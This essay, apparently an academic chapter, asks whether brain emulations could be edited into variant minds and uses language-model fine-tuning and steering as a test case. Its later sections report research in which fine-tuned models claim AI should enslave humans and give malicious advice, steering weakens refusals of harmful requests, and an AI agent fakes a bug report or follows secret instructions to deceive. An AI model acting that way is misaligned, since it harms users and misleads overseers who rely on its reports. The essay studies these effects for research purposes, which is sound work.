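An emulation is a long list of numbers and the rules for updating them. Its owner can read and change any of these numbers, but nobody has this kind of access to a living brain. To activate a type of neuron in real flies, Shiu and colleagues needed flies bred for the purpose, and the collection they used covered 138 types in the fly's main feeding area. In the model, they could silence any neuron with a small change to the program and undo the change afterwards.

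If the owner can edit the emulation, they can get some variant by trial and error unless almost every change breaks it. The fly model suggests that many changes would leave at least a simple reflex working. In that model, 47 neurons respond to sugar and can make MN9 fire, but when each was silenced on its own, only 14 of them noticeably weakened MN9's response. Silencing had less effect when the taste of sugar was stronger. If a human emulation tolerated changes at all like this, and running it produced a mind, the weak conclusion would follow almost immediately.

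An emulation would also allow changes that a behavioural predictor would not. Zanichelli and colleagues imagine a language model trained on someone's diary. If asked about a childhood event that the diary never mentions, the model would probably invent an answer. An accurate emulation of the writer's brain would contain the memory in its synapses, and the writer could delete it if she knew which ones to change.

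## Getting the mind one wants and not merely a different one

The owner of a brain emulation can change any number in it but may not know which number to change. In *The Age of Em*, the economist Robin Hanson (2016) describes a future economy staffed by brain emulations. He expects that people will still understand brains too poorly to usefully reorganise an emulation "beyond a limited set of tweaks".

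Hanson supposes that 1,000 useful tweaks are available. If an owner could switch each of them on or off without disturbing the rest, she could make 2^1000 versions of every em, far more than there are atoms in the observable universe. But she still couldn't produce a trait that no known tweak affected.

In Hanson's scenario, employers get most of the workers they want without tweaking anyone's mind. They scan highly productive people, train one copy for a job, and then copy the trained em as often as they like. He expects most wages to go to copies of about a thousand humans. Somebody who wants a patient accountant can look for one among billions of people and, if necessary, train her before copying her. Employers already choose workers in roughly this way. But selection and training can't produce a mind outside the human range, or a particular person with one thing changed.

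### A program without its source code

Hanson explained his pessimism about redesign to the journalist John Horgan in *When Simulations Replace Reality*. He compared an em to an old program running on a new computer through an emulator. The em's makers would not need to understand it, and it would inherit its desires from what Hanson calls the "spaghetti code" that evolution gave humans, which is so tangled that a change in one place causes trouble in another. Programmers who write an AI directly can state its desires explicitly.

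Hanson (2016) defended the comparison in *Critical take on The Age of Em*, a mailing-list debate with Rafal Smigrodzki. He asked Smigrodzki to imagine dozens of decades-old financial programs that do similar jobs and exist only as machine code, without the source code. Extracting a generic program that did the same jobs would be very hard, and Hanson thinks extracting a generic mind from human brains would be hard for the same reason.

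Smigrodzki replied that brains are a different type of software. Ems would differ only slightly from one another, whereas programs come in many languages and styles. Brains are also modular, he said, with separable parts that do separate jobs. They don't come with programmers' comments, but whole sciences describe them, and those sciences will have advanced enormously by the time anyone can build an em. Most importantly, a brain organises itself from a few principles as it takes in experience, whereas programmers wrote the financial software line by line. A builder who knew those principles could make a generic mind without deciphering anybody's memories.

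As evidence of modularity, he pointed to devices that let people move a limb by thought. A few hundred electrodes and some software can bypass the cerebellum, the spinal cord and other structures. He expected ems to be able to keep their important memories and attitudes and discard the rest.

Hanson answered that plenty of software learns from data too, and that this would not help somebody who had only the object code of old statistical programs. He said nobody knows that brains are more modular than ordinary software, that their few principles would work without masses of other detail, or that all parts of the brain use the same "language". He also asked whether Smigrodzki believed in software rot, the tendency of old programs to become harder to change, which programmers try to reverse by reorganising the code, with limited success. He considered the limb devices a single piece of evidence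 and the rest wishful thinking.

The limb devices are weak evidence because they show only that engineers can find a place where the brain's commands are readable, with help from users who adjust to the device through practice. They don't show that engineers can change what somebody wants to do. Smigrodzki's argument about size is much better. The human genome has about 3 billion letters, which fit into roughly 750 megabytes, while a list of an adult's synapses would fill about 2 petabytes, nearly three million times as much. Most of the detail in an adult brain must therefore come from growth and experience. Biologists have also read the genome in full, so in one sense they already have the source code, but they may still be unable to predict from it what the resulting mind will be like.

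### Recipes that have to run

Genes direct steps of growth rather than listing the brain's connections, and each step acts on whatever the earlier steps have produced. The neurobiologist Peter Robin Hiesinger, who studies how the brains of flies wire themselves, argues in *The Self-Assembling Brain* (2021) that there may be no quicker way to find out what a changed gene does to the finished brain than to let the brain grow.

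Hiesinger illustrates this with a simple system called Rule 110. It consists of a row of cells, each black or white. At every step, each cell's next colour depends on its current colour and those of its two neighbours. Three cells can have eight combinations of colours, so the whole rule is a table with eight entries. Yet Matthew Cook proved that Rule 110 can carry out any computation that a computer can, so no general shortcut exists for predicting what it will eventually do.

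Rule 110 can carry out any computation, but changing one of its eight entries can remove that ability. Under Rule 110, a black cell with a white neighbour on its left and a black one on its right stays black. If it turns white instead, the result is Rule 102, which draws a regular pattern of nested triangles when it starts from a single black cell. A mathematician can calculate the millionth row of that pattern without drawing the others.

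Geneticists know what many mutations do to the brain, mostly because people or animals with those mutations have already grown up. To find out what a new mutation does, a designer would have to grow a brain or simulate its growth, and then wait while it learned. She can avoid this by editing the emulation of an adult instead of the genome. Each edit would then take effect at once, but she would be working with Hanson's object code, in which nothing is labelled.

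### From a trait to a change

Running an emulation shows what behaviour a given setting of its parts produces. A designer needs to do the reverse and find a setting that produces the behaviour she wants. Degeneracy, in which different settings produce the same behaviour, affects this search in several ways. Astrid Prinz, Dirk Bucher and Eve Marder demonstrated degeneracy in 2004 with a circuit that controls rhythmic movements in a lobster's stomach. They simulated more than 20 million versions of a three-cell model, varying the cells' properties and the strengths of their connections. About 450,000 versions, or 2 per cent, produced a rhythm like a real lobster's. A connection that was strong in one of these was often weak in another.

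Degeneracy makes it easier to get some working variant, because so many settings work. It also means instructions for changing one brain may be useless for another. Marder's laboratory later warmed the same kind of circuit in crabs. The circuits kept similar rhythms at ordinary temperatures but failed in different ways in different animals when they became too hot. Similarly, an edit that made one person calmer could have a different effect on somebody equally anxious.

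Averages are unreliable too. In 2002 Jorge Golowasch, Marder and colleagues took model neurons that behaved alike, averaged their settings, and got a model neuron that behaved differently. If the builders of the first emulations average the measurements that Schons expects them to combine, they may build a brain whose parts do not work well together.

Side effects are a more familiar difficulty. Suppose that an emulation has two adjustable quantities, p and q, and that experiments have shown how small changes in them affect fear and memory:

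change in fear = −2p − q,

change in memory = −p − q.

Raising p by 1 lowers fear by 2 points and memory by 1 point. Raising q by 1 lowers both by 1 point. A designer who wants fear to fall by 1 point and memory to stay the same needs p + q = 0 and 2p + q = 1. The solution is p = 1 and q = −1. She has to lower q, which by itself increases fear, to restore the memory lost by raising p.

She can solve the equations without a theory of fear, because she can find their four numbers by trying changes on the emulation and measuring the results. This is the strongest reason to think Hanson's limited set of tweaks could grow. However, the numbers hold only for small changes. She also needs another adjustable quantity for each further trait she wants to protect, and she can't protect a trait she hasn't thought of measuring.

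### Small causes and large losses

People already alter their minds chemically, and these changes seldom affect only one mental function. Benzodiazepines, a family of tranquillisers, reduce anxiety but also make it harder to form new memories. Drugs such as Prozac, which raise the level of serotonin between neurons, alter how people respond to emotional events. A night without sleep impairs both memory and mood. Mandelbaum complains that a wiring diagram leaves out the brain's chemistry. Hanson replies in *J. Phil. Critique of Ems* that hardly anyone expected the wiring to be enough.

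He is right about copying, but for the designer these chemicals are ready-made ways of changing a mind. If her emulation includes the receptors that a tranquilliser acts on, she can simulate the drug. She can also confine it to one region, which no pill does, so that it might quieten the circuits involved in fear without reaching those that store memories. Whether this would work depends on how separate those circuits are, which Hanson and Smigrodzki were arguing about.

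The evidence on single genes is much weaker. The enzyme COMT breaks down dopamine, and a common variant of its gene changes one of the enzyme's amino acids. In 2001 Michael Egan and colleagues linked this variant to performance on the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, and COMT became a favourite example of a tiny genetic difference with a noticeable effect on thought. When Barnett, Scoriels and Munafò pooled the accumulated studies in 2008, they found little or no effect on most tests. A designer who changed the gene because of the early reports would have got nearly the same mind.

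Large losses of tissue can also have less effect than one might expect. Surgeons sometimes treat severe epilepsy in children by removing or disconnecting half of the brain, and many of these children still learn to speak and go to school. Yet in 1953 a surgeon removed a much smaller amount of tissue from both temporal lobes of a young man, Henry Molaison. For the rest of his life he could hardly form a lasting new memory, though his intelligence and most of his older memories survived.

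Molaison's case partly supports Smigrodzki, since it shows that at least one ability depends heavily on a particular part of the brain. But the surgeon was trying to stop his seizures and did not know he would destroy his memory. Neurologists learned what the tissue did from what happened to him. They could not have predicted the effect of a change from its size, whether measured in tissue removed or amino acids replaced.

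### Extendible methods

Chalmers gives a related reason for doubting that emulation alone will lead to better minds. His argument that people will build an AI more intelligent than any human depends on finding an extendible method, one that its users can easily improve. He thinks direct programming, machine learning and artificial evolution are probably extendible. A programmer can revise a program, and somebody who has trained one system can improve the learning algorithm and train another. Emulation, like reproduction, is not obviously extendible.

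Chalmers still treats emulation as one possible stage in the search for an extendible method. Emulated brains might speed up research by running on faster hardware or in large groups, and experiments on them might teach people enough about cognition to find such a method.

Two AI researchers who commented on Chalmers's paper doubted that the search would succeed. Igor Aleksander argued that designing a system more intelligent than a human requires complete self-knowledge and a complete psychology. Chalmers replied that people could emulate a brain by brute force and acquire the theory afterwards, "once one can experiment easily with the emulation". Awret (2012), in *Introduction*, reports that Drew McDermott argued against extendibility for programming, learning and evolution, and held that even hardware improves through unpredictable breakthroughs rather than smoothly. McDermott also said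 that no method is extendible without limit. Chalmers answered that this part of his own argument needs only a small, finite extension, from human level to slightly above it.

McDermott also attempted a proof from the conjecture that no fast method exists for solving NP-hard problems. The proof assumed that each improved program must quickly solve every problem in a class, at larger and larger sizes. Critics pointed out that a program could far surpass humans without doing this, and McDermott agreed.

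Chalmers's reply about small extensions fits the argument for variant minds, which requires only a slight difference. His reply to Aleksander fits it less well. If the theory comes only after experiments on the emulation, then an accurate model does not by itself tell anybody how to build the mind they want, though it gives them something to experiment on. How much progress they make depends on how many experiments they need and the resources each one requires.

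Intelligence is also an unusually convenient target. Chalmers expects a more intelligent system to be better at designing intelligent systems, so each improvement helps with the next. He finds it much less plausible that skill at design goes with happiness, and the same is true of most traits someone might want in a mind. Making an em kinder, for example, would not in itself make a team better at producing kind ems.

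### Vary, run, test, keep

People can get what they want without understanding it if they make many variants, test them, and keep the best. Evolution produced human minds this way, with survival as the test. Reproduction still supplies over a hundred million new variants a year in the form of babies, although parents have very little say in the result.

Breeders can choose a mental trait in advance and get it without a model of the animal's brain. In 1959 the geneticist Dmitry Belyaev began breeding silver foxes in Siberia and let only the tamest reproduce. By the tenth generation, 18 per cent of the pups were eager for human company, whimpering for attention and licking their handlers like dogs, and by the twentieth, 35 per cent were. Doctors found the first antidepressant with even less planning. In the early 1950s they gave the drug iproniazid to patients with tuberculosis and noticed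 that it made them remarkably cheerful.

Getting the mind one wants therefore does not always require a model that explains how the mind works. A designer with a running emulation and a good test for the trait she wants could select for it as Belyaev did, but with faster generations and more exact edits. Leaving aside what the failed versions might suffer, her main difficulty would be the expense.

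A human emulation might need about 20,000 of Nvidia's H100 processors, mostly because holding the state of all the synapses takes that much memory. At a rental price of $2 an hour for each processor, an hour of emulated life costs $40,000. Testing one variant for 100 hours then costs $4 million, and testing 1,000 variants costs $4 billion. These figures are very rough, and the emulation might need half or twice as many processors. If it could run at five times human speed on the same machines, testing all 1,000 variants would cost $800 million.

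Computing capacity, like money, limits the search. By one forecast, the world will have processors equivalent to about 40 million H100s at the end of 2026. One per cent of that capacity could run only 20 emulations at a time, so if they ran at human speed, the search would take about seven months.

Four days may be long enough to test somebody's memory for digits, but not to show whether she recovers from disappointments within a few weeks. The cost rises steeply for traits that take time to appear, and even more steeply if the designer edits the genome and has to raise each variant from birth. The table gives the cost at today's rental price and at a thousandth of that price, excluding the cost of simulating the growth of brain tissue.

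| Search | Emulated hours | At $40,000 an hour | At $40 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 variants for 100 hours each | 100,000 | $4 billion | $4 million |
| 1,000 variants for a year each | 8.8 million | $351 billion | $351 million |
| 1,000 variants from birth to age 20 | 175 million | $7 trillion | $7 billion |

A thousand variants may also be far too few. If a random edit has a probability π of producing the wanted trait and leaving the rest of the mind in order, then the chance of at least one success in N attempts is

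1 − (1 − π)^N.

With N = 1,000 and π = 1/1,000, the chance that at least one variant has the trait is 63 per cent. With π at one in a million, it is only 0.1 per cent. If one variant has the trait and the test wrongly passes 1 per cent of the others, about eleven will pass, and only one of them will have the trait. Retesting those eleven would cost $44 million, a small part of the total.

Breeders avoid the worst of these odds by working in stages. Suppose a trait needs ten separate changes, and a designer has to try about 100 edits to find each one. If every change helps a little on its own, she can find and keep them one at a time, in about 1,000 attempts. If the changes do nothing until all ten are in place, she will need about 100^10, or 10^20. Belyaev could work in stages because some foxes were already slightly tamer than others. Working in stages would fail for intelligence if every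 small change to the human mind reduced it, which Chalmers finds implausible but does not rule out. For most other traits, nobody knows whether small steps would be enough.

### Cheaper runs and better directions

If the price of computing halved every two and a half years, it would fall a thousandfold in about 25 years, and the shortest search in the table would cost $4 million. A designer might not have to wait that long if she could train a smaller, cheaper network to imitate the emulation. But she would then be testing her edits on a behavioural predictor. If it had learned only how the original person behaves, it might mispredict their effects on the emulation, as Centaur can mispredict how people behave in unfamiliar conditions.

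Gradient methods, which engineers use to train artificial neural networks, could save much more. The gradient of a score is a list that gives, for each adjustable number in a model, how much the score would rise if that number increased slightly. The designer could compile this list by changing one synapse at a time and running the emulation for an hour after each change, but with 170 trillion synapses, this would cost about $7 billion billion. Backpropagation works backwards from the score through every step of a run and produces the whole list for a few times the cost of the run. The designer could then change every synapse slightly in whichever direction raises the score, and repeat.

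Gradient methods are hard to apply to brains. A neuron either fires or does not, so a tiny change to a synapse usually has no effect and occasionally has a sudden one. Researchers have to substitute a smoother rule to get a usable gradient. An emulation might also take 10,000 steps for each second of activity, so a 100-hour test would contain 3.6 billion steps. In a chaotic system, the calculated effect of an early change grows over those steps until the gradient is useless. Gradients would probably be most useful for traits that appear within seconds, such as the speed of a decision, and the designer would still need to express what she wanted as a number.

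### Why protein designers succeeded

Biochemists have recently gone from an accurate model to new designs in a field that once looked nearly as difficult. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape, which largely determines what the protein does. There are 20 kinds of amino acid, so a chain of 100 has about 10^130 possible sequences. In 2020 Google DeepMind presented AlphaFold 2, a program that predicts the shape from the sequence, often about as accurately as experiments can measure it.

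Designers soon used programs that predict a protein's shape to design new proteins. Ivan Anishchenko and colleagues (2021) used trRosetta, a program that predates AlphaFold 2. They started with random sequences, changed one amino acid at a time, and kept the changes that made the predicted shape more definite. Nearly all of this trial and error took place on a computer. They then made 129 of the resulting proteins in bacteria. Of these, 27 appeared to fold as predicted, and the three whose structures the team determined in detail closely matched the predictions. BindCraft, which Martin Pacesa and colleagues published in 2025, instead uses gradients, working backwards through AlphaFold 2 to find proteins that stick to a chosen target. In laboratory tests, between 10 and 100 per cent of its designs worked, depending on the target.

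By the definitions used for minds, AlphaFold 2 is only a behavioural predictor, because it gives a protein's final shape without following the process of folding. It can still guide design because its input is the sequence, which is what the designer changes. Centaur's input is a description of a task, but the designer of a mind wants to change the person doing the task. A model that predicted behaviour from a brain's settings would be as useful to her as AlphaFold 2 is to biochemists. But AlphaFold 2 learned from well over 100,000 known structures, each paired with its sequence, and nobody has a collection of brains paired with records of their owners' behaviour.

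Protein designers also had fast predictions, clear targets and cheap tests. Predicting the shape of a small protein takes seconds or minutes on one processor. A chemist can specify the target, such as a site on a virus where the new protein should stick, atom by atom. To test a design, a laboratory orders the DNA, grows the protein in bacteria and measures whether it sticks, within a few weeks and for a modest sum. These advantages helped even before accurate prediction arrived. In 2003, Brian Kuhlman, David Baker and colleagues designed a protein with a shape unknown in nature, using a much cruder model of how atoms attract and repel one another.

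The comparison is less encouraging about slight differences. In 2022 Gwen Buel and Kylie Walters tested AlphaFold 2 on proteins with single mutations known to disrupt their structure, and it predicted almost the same shapes as for the unmutated proteins. A program can be good enough to help design a new protein and still miss the effect of changing one amino acid in an existing one. An emulation might do better, since it would compute the consequences of a change step by step, but its owner would want to check this before trusting it with a small edit to a particular person.

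Simulating a mind is slow at present, though this could change as computing becomes cheaper. Traits that take months to show would be expensive to test. How clear the target is depends on the trait. Somebody who wants an em that can repeat twelve digits after hearing them once has a target as definite as a binding site, and can test for it in a minute. Somebody who wants an em with better judgement would first have to decide what to measure, and a search would then find the variant that scored highest on that measure, even if its judgement was no better.

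## Artificial neural networks as a test case

Nobody has an emulation of a human brain to experiment on, but anyone with a suitable computer can download a language model such as Llama 3.1, which Binz's team turned into Centaur. The files contain every number in the network and the rules for using them, so whoever has them can run the model, copy it exactly and change any part of it. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) points out that researchers can measure, replicate and manipulate the workings of these models in ways that they can't with a brain, yet they agree little on how to explain what they find. Whether or not language models have minds, researchers can therefore use them to test how much an exact description of a system helps someone build a slightly different one.

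### A chip with a complete wiring diagram

An investigator can have complete data on a machine much simpler than a brain and still not understand it. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) applied the standard methods of neuroscience to the MOS 6502, the processor in the Apple I home computer. Others had already photographed the chip under a microscope, traced the connections among its 3,510 transistors, and written a simulation accurate enough to run old video games. Jonas and Kording treated three of these games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, as if they were an animal's behaviour.

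"Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?" describes an experiment that removed one transistor at a time from a simulated chip and checked whether each of three games still started. Removing any of 1,565 transistors made no difference, and removing any of another 1,560 stopped all three games. Removing any of the other 385 stopped only one or two. Engineers know that these 385 transistors do simple jobs, such as adding binary digits, that only some of the games need while starting up. A neuroscientist who didn't know this might call a transistor that only Donkey Kong needed the Donkey Kong transistor.

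Other methods were just as misleading. Some transistors switched on more or less often depending on the brightness of the last pixel displayed, although they had no direct role in setting it. The average activity in each area of the chip had rhythms that looked like brain waves, but they were by-products of the computation. Jonas and Kording also used a technique that treats one signal as influencing another if it helps to forecast it. This correctly showed that the chip's registers (small stores of numbers) affect its accumulator (which holds results), but in Pitfall it missed the accumulator's influence on the registers.

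The researchers had a perfect emulation, but their analysis of it did not give them an explanatory model. The chip's designers had one because they knew which circuits added numbers and which stored them. With that knowledge, making a variant to a given specification is routine. Ricoh made a version of the 6502 for the Nintendo Entertainment System that could not do decimal arithmetic but otherwise carried out the same instructions.

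The experiment was somewhat unfair to neuroscience. Jonas and Kording concede that removing transistors would have taught them more if they could have made the chip repeat a single operation. Silencing neurons in the model fly was informative because Shiu's team tested one reflex at a time and already knew where it began and ended. A complete wiring diagram is much more useful to someone who already has a good idea of what some of the parts do.

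### The recipe and the result

Unlike the chip, a language model has circuits that nobody designed. An engineer writes a recipe with three main ingredients: an architecture, which fixes how the numerical units connect; an objective, which is the score that training is meant to improve; and a learning rule, which determines how each connection strength, or weight, changes after an error. A computer then applies the recipe to a large collection of data. Lillicrap and Kording (2019), in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, note that the recipe for a network that recognises objects can take fewer than 100 lines of code, while the trained network has millions of weights. They argue that engineers understand the recipe far better than the trained network.

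Lillicrap and Kording think this is because most of the information in the weights comes from the world, which is full of details that no short rule implies. Adults know, for example, that balloons are made of rubber or foil and that clowns often hold them. Some tasks have a short solution. There are 255,168 possible games of tic-tac-toe, but a player who follows three rules will never lose. Nobody has found a similarly short set of rules for the board game Go. When Lillicrap and Kording wrote, computer scientists could not readily compress a network trained on ImageNet to fewer than about 100,000 adjustable numbers, and no human could make sense of those either.

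Lillicrap and Kording conclude that anyone who wants to alter a network should prefer the recipe to the weights, which alone are not very useful beyond the task they were trained for. This turned out to be only half right. Binz's team made Centaur from Llama's weights without Meta's original training data. The team needed a learning rule that works on any network of this type, but did not need to know what any single weight was for, so knowing how networks learn was more useful to them than knowing how this one worked.

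Changing the recipe gives only coarse control. An engineer who leaves all French text out of the training data can be fairly sure that the network will speak poor French. But no part of the recipe sets how much the network flatters its users, and she has to retrain the network to see what a change does, much as Hiesinger's geneticist has to grow the brain. Lillicrap and Kording recommend that neuroscientists ask how the brain learns to work instead of how it works. Their advice is more useful for raising a new mind from infancy than for editing an adult one.

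### Fine-tuning, steering and merging

Engineers usually make a variant by changing a network that somebody has already trained. In fine-tuning, the method that produced Centaur, the weights θ change at each step by the rule

θ ← θ − η∇L(θ),

where L measures how badly the network fits the new examples, ∇L is its gradient, and η sets the size of the step. A popular shortcut, which Binz's team used, trains only a small addition to a table of weights W:

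W′ = W + BA.

If W has 4,096 rows and columns, B might have 4,096 rows and 32 columns, and A might have 32 rows and 4,096 columns. The engineer then adjusts about 262,000 numbers instead of 16.8 million. She has to know what good answers look like and collect enough of them, usually a few thousand, but the gradient determines which numbers to change.

Steering alters the network's activity and leaves its weights alone. A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words. For each token, a long list of numbers called an activation passes through the network's layers, and every layer adds something to it. To steer the model, an engineer adds a fixed list v, multiplied by a strength α, to the activation h at one layer:

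h′ = h + αv.

In 2025 Runjin Chen and colleagues published an automatic way to find such a v for a personality trait, which they call a persona vector. The method needs only a description of the trait in ordinary language, according to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025). A program uses the description to get the model to produce responses with and without the trait, averages the activations in each group, and subtracts one average from the other. The engineer therefore must be able to bring out the trait and recognise it. She also has to choose a layer and a strength, usually by trying several, but she can do all this without knowing how the network uses the vector.

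The third method, merging, combines the weights of several networks. Gabriel Ilharco and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned a small language model, GPT-2, on toxic text, worked out how much each weight had changed, and subtracted those changes from the original weights. The share of toxic responses fell from 4.8 to 0.8 per cent. An engineer who merges networks needs to know that they started from the same trained weights, because unrelated networks can do the same job with their parts in a different order. Suppose that two tiny networks each have two hidden units and return whatever number x they receive:

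- network 1: 1 · max(0, x) + (−1) · max(0, −x) = x;
- network 2: (−1) · max(0, −x) + 1 · max(0, x) = x.

The two networks differ only in which unit comes first. But averaging their weights unit by unit makes every weight zero, so the merged network outputs 0 for every input. An attempt to blend two people's brains synapse by synapse could fail in the same way.

### A narrow change with broad effects

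Fine-tuning reliably makes a network do more of what the examples show, but it may also change much else. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o, then one of OpenAI's main models, on 6,000 coding requests paired with answers that contained security flaws but did not mention them. The new model wrote insecure code, as expected, but it also produced claims that AI should enslave humans and malicious advice on subjects unrelated to programming. On eight questions that the team had selected, about 20 per cent of its answers were misaligned, which here means roughly that they showed ill will towards people. The original model gave no such answers. The team called this effect emergent misalignment. It did not appear when the requests explained that the insecure code was for a computer security class.

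At OpenAI, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, produced the same effect with bad advice about health, law, car maintenance and other subjects, but not with good advice. A model trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank when asked for quick ways to make money. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, fine-tuned four openly available models on subtly harmful advice and got misalignment rates of 17 to 35 per cent, compared with less than half a per cent after harmless advice.

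These percentages are rough. Another language model usually grades the answers, and Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) note in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* that the rates depend on the choice of questions, grader and cut-off. They tested 8 models and 13 sets of training data, and found that models with similar overall rates can misbehave in very different ways.

Wang and colleagues attribute the effect to the model's original training text, which included many unpleasant characters. Fine-tuning on bad answers may strengthen the model's tendency to write as one of them. The team looked for such characters using a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks activations down into many "features", each active in certain kinds of text. One feature, which they call a toxic persona, became more active in every misaligned model they examined. Steering the original GPT-4o towards this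 feature made it misaligned, and steering the misaligned models away from it suppressed the effect.

Vetter and colleagues found similar features in other models. Adding one to Google's Gemma 3 produced a misalignment rate of 62 per cent, well above any they had achieved by fine-tuning, and subtracting one from a misaligned Gemma 2 lowered the rate to about 1 per cent. But only a fifth of the 30 or so promising features they picked in each model, mostly by reading descriptions, caused misalignment. They could not tell which features would work from how much fine-tuning had changed their activity. Features chosen at random almost never worked, so the descriptions helped, but the researchers still had to test each feature.

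A rival explanation makes less use of characters. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, took models that had not yet been fine-tuned and recorded their activations for the training examples and for 822 test questions. They measured how far each question was from the centre of the training examples:

distance = 1 − cos(h, c),

where h is the activation for the question and c is the average activation for the examples. After fine-tuning, the closer questions got more evil answers. The average rank correlation across twelve combinations of model and data was −0.73, where −1 would mean a perfect match. This figure flatters the method a little, because the team averaged the questions in groups of up to 20 and used the layer that gave the best result. But Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, also found that activations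 recorded before fine-tuning could predict how well aligned the answers would be afterwards.

Li and colleagues then rewrote medical advice as computer code, and insecure code as advice, without changing the content. Misalignment fell by about half on average. They also identified a direction that they associated with misalignment in a model trained on insecure code. When they removed this direction from a copy trained on bad medical advice, that copy became more misaligned. If fine-tuning simply made a single evil character more active, removing the direction should have reduced misalignment.

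Each explanation may be right about some cases. In both, how far a change spreads depends on which things the network processes similarly, and these may not be things people would call similar. A programmer sees a flaw in a few lines of code, but the network may process those lines much as it processes villainy. A designer of minds could expect the same trouble with a trait such as fear, but Li's method suggests a partial remedy. The distances come from the unaltered network, so the designer could estimate where a change would spread before making it, even without being able to explain how the network works.

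Reversing a change may be harder than it appears. Wang and colleagues needed only 200 harmless training examples to remove the misalignment caused by insecure code. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) traces much of the quick recovery in similar experiments to the lengths of the responses in the training data. Once the lengths matched, further training could repeatedly push the models in and out of misalignment.

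### Turning one trait up or down

A persona vector targets a trait directly and often changes mainly that trait. In *PERSONA* (2026), adding a vector for nervousness raised the model's nervousness score by 83.8 points and its carelessness score by 15.4. A designer who didn't want the added carelessness could subtract some of the carelessness vector, just as the owner of the emulation corrected for lost memory by lowering q.

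This works as long as the effects add up, but they often don't. *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation* (2026) reports tests of 36 vectors in combinations of up to four. As more were combined, each trait became weaker and the text less coherent. Single vectors also had less effect when the model wrote summaries or emails than when it answered the kind of prompt they came from. *Controllable and explainable personality sliders for LLMs at inference time* (2026) identifies interference between traits as the main obstacle to setting several at once. Its remedy is to find the vectors one at a time, with the earlier ones already applied. According to *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026), even a single vector that works on average may have no effect on some inputs and the opposite effect on others.

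Some side effects are in traits that nobody thought to measure. Chen's team recommends preventative steering when fine-tuning would teach a model a bad habit, such as making up facts. Engineers add the vector for the habit during fine-tuning and remove it afterwards. Because the vector already supplies the habit, fine-tuning is less likely to build it into the weights. Chen and a colleague had checked that this preserves the model's general knowledge. Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, also checked whether the model still refused harmful requests.

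| Model | Harmful requests that succeeded, no steering | Same, strongest steering | Made-up facts score, strongest steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, 8 billion weights | 61.0% | 22.0% | 94.6% |
| Qwen, 7 billion weights | 72.3% | 4.4% | 77.3% |
| Qwen, 14 billion weights | 91.2% | 6.3% | 70.0% |

Without steering, the scores for making up facts were between 89 and 100 per cent. So the vector did little to prevent made-up facts, but it had a very large effect on refusals, while scores for general knowledge barely changed. Tang and colleagues suggest that the fine-tuning data had weakened the models' refusals and that steering mostly prevented this damage. They ran each test only once, so the exact figures may change if the tests are repeated. The side effect was welcome in these cases, but a vector for sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear, slightly increased the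 success of harmful requests in Llama, from 8.2 to 11.9 per cent.

*Does Steering Break Your Model?* (2026) compares steering methods on eleven kinds of side effect in two of Google's smaller models. Stronger steering generally did more damage, and no steering method was clearly better than prompting the model to behave in the desired way. Prompting may therefore work as well for someone who only wants different behaviour, but it does not make a variant, because in Sandberg and Bostrom's terms it changes the input I and leaves the rule f alone.

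### Understanding that came after building

Anthropic released a model called Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025. The following July, Wes Gurnee and colleagues at the company described a structure inside it that nobody had designed, in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. They had looked for internal activity that corresponds to words the model is ready to produce, whether or not it goes on to produce them. For each layer ℓ they calculated how a small change in the activation there would affect activations at the final layer, for the same token and later ones, and averaged the answer over a thousand texts:

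J_ℓ = E[∂h_final / ∂h_ℓ].

From this they worked out a direction in the activations for each word in the model's vocabulary. They gave the model the sentence "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". In the middle layers, the activation pointed strongly in the direction for "spider", a word that appears in neither the sentence nor the answer. When they swapped the amounts of "spider" and "ant" in the activation, the answer changed from 8 to 6. In a set of 50 questions that also required an unstated intermediate step, such swaps produced the intended answer 70 per cent of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and 54 per cent in a smaller model, Haiku 4.5.

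Gurnee and colleagues compare these directions to a "global workspace", which some neuroscientists believe the brain has. On this theory, a small amount of information is available to many processes at once, so people can report it and reason with it, while most of the brain's work is automatic. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) gives the example of planning where to shop while breathing is controlled automatically. The model showed a similar division. When the researchers replaced "Spanish" with "French" while the model was processing a Spanish passage, it called the language French and named Victor Hugo as an author who wrote in it. But when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish.

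Their edits were less reliable when they used the same swap in many different questions. Replacing "France" with "China" changed the model's answers about the country's capital, language and continent. But across countries, months, animals and numbers, only 76 of 192 swaps worked, and 101 worked at double strength. Most of the failures involved concepts that had shown up only weakly before the edit. One reason may be that the method finds directions only for single tokens, and many concepts have longer names or no name.

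The discovery also suggested a new way to make a variant. If the model reasons silently with concepts it is ready to put into words, training it to say something when asked might change what it does when nobody asks. The team took ten thousand unfinished tasks, added a question prompting Haiku 4.5 to stop and reflect, and trained it to answer with thoughts about honesty and other principles. They then tested it without the question. In one test, the model had to report on a search for software bugs in which an AI agent had found nothing and faked a bug. The model's average dishonesty score, on a scale from 0 to 1, fell from 0.25 to 0.07 after the training. Erasing 176 directions for words related to ethics and reflection brought the trained model's score back to 0.22, but the same erasure made no difference to the original model's score.

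A second test, which gave the model professional roles with secret instructions to deceive people, provides weaker evidence. Training lowered the model's deception score from 0.38 to 0.05, and erasing 63 directions raised it to 0.23. But the same erasure also raised the original model's score from 0.38 to 0.48, so some of those directions were already limiting deception before the training.

Here researchers chose a change based on something they had learned about how the model works, and it had the effect they predicted. They used their theory to decide what training examples to write, but left gradient descent to determine the changes to the weights. They made the discovery by experimenting on a finished model, which is how Chalmers thought people would get a theory of the mind from an emulation.

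### Which lessons apply to brains

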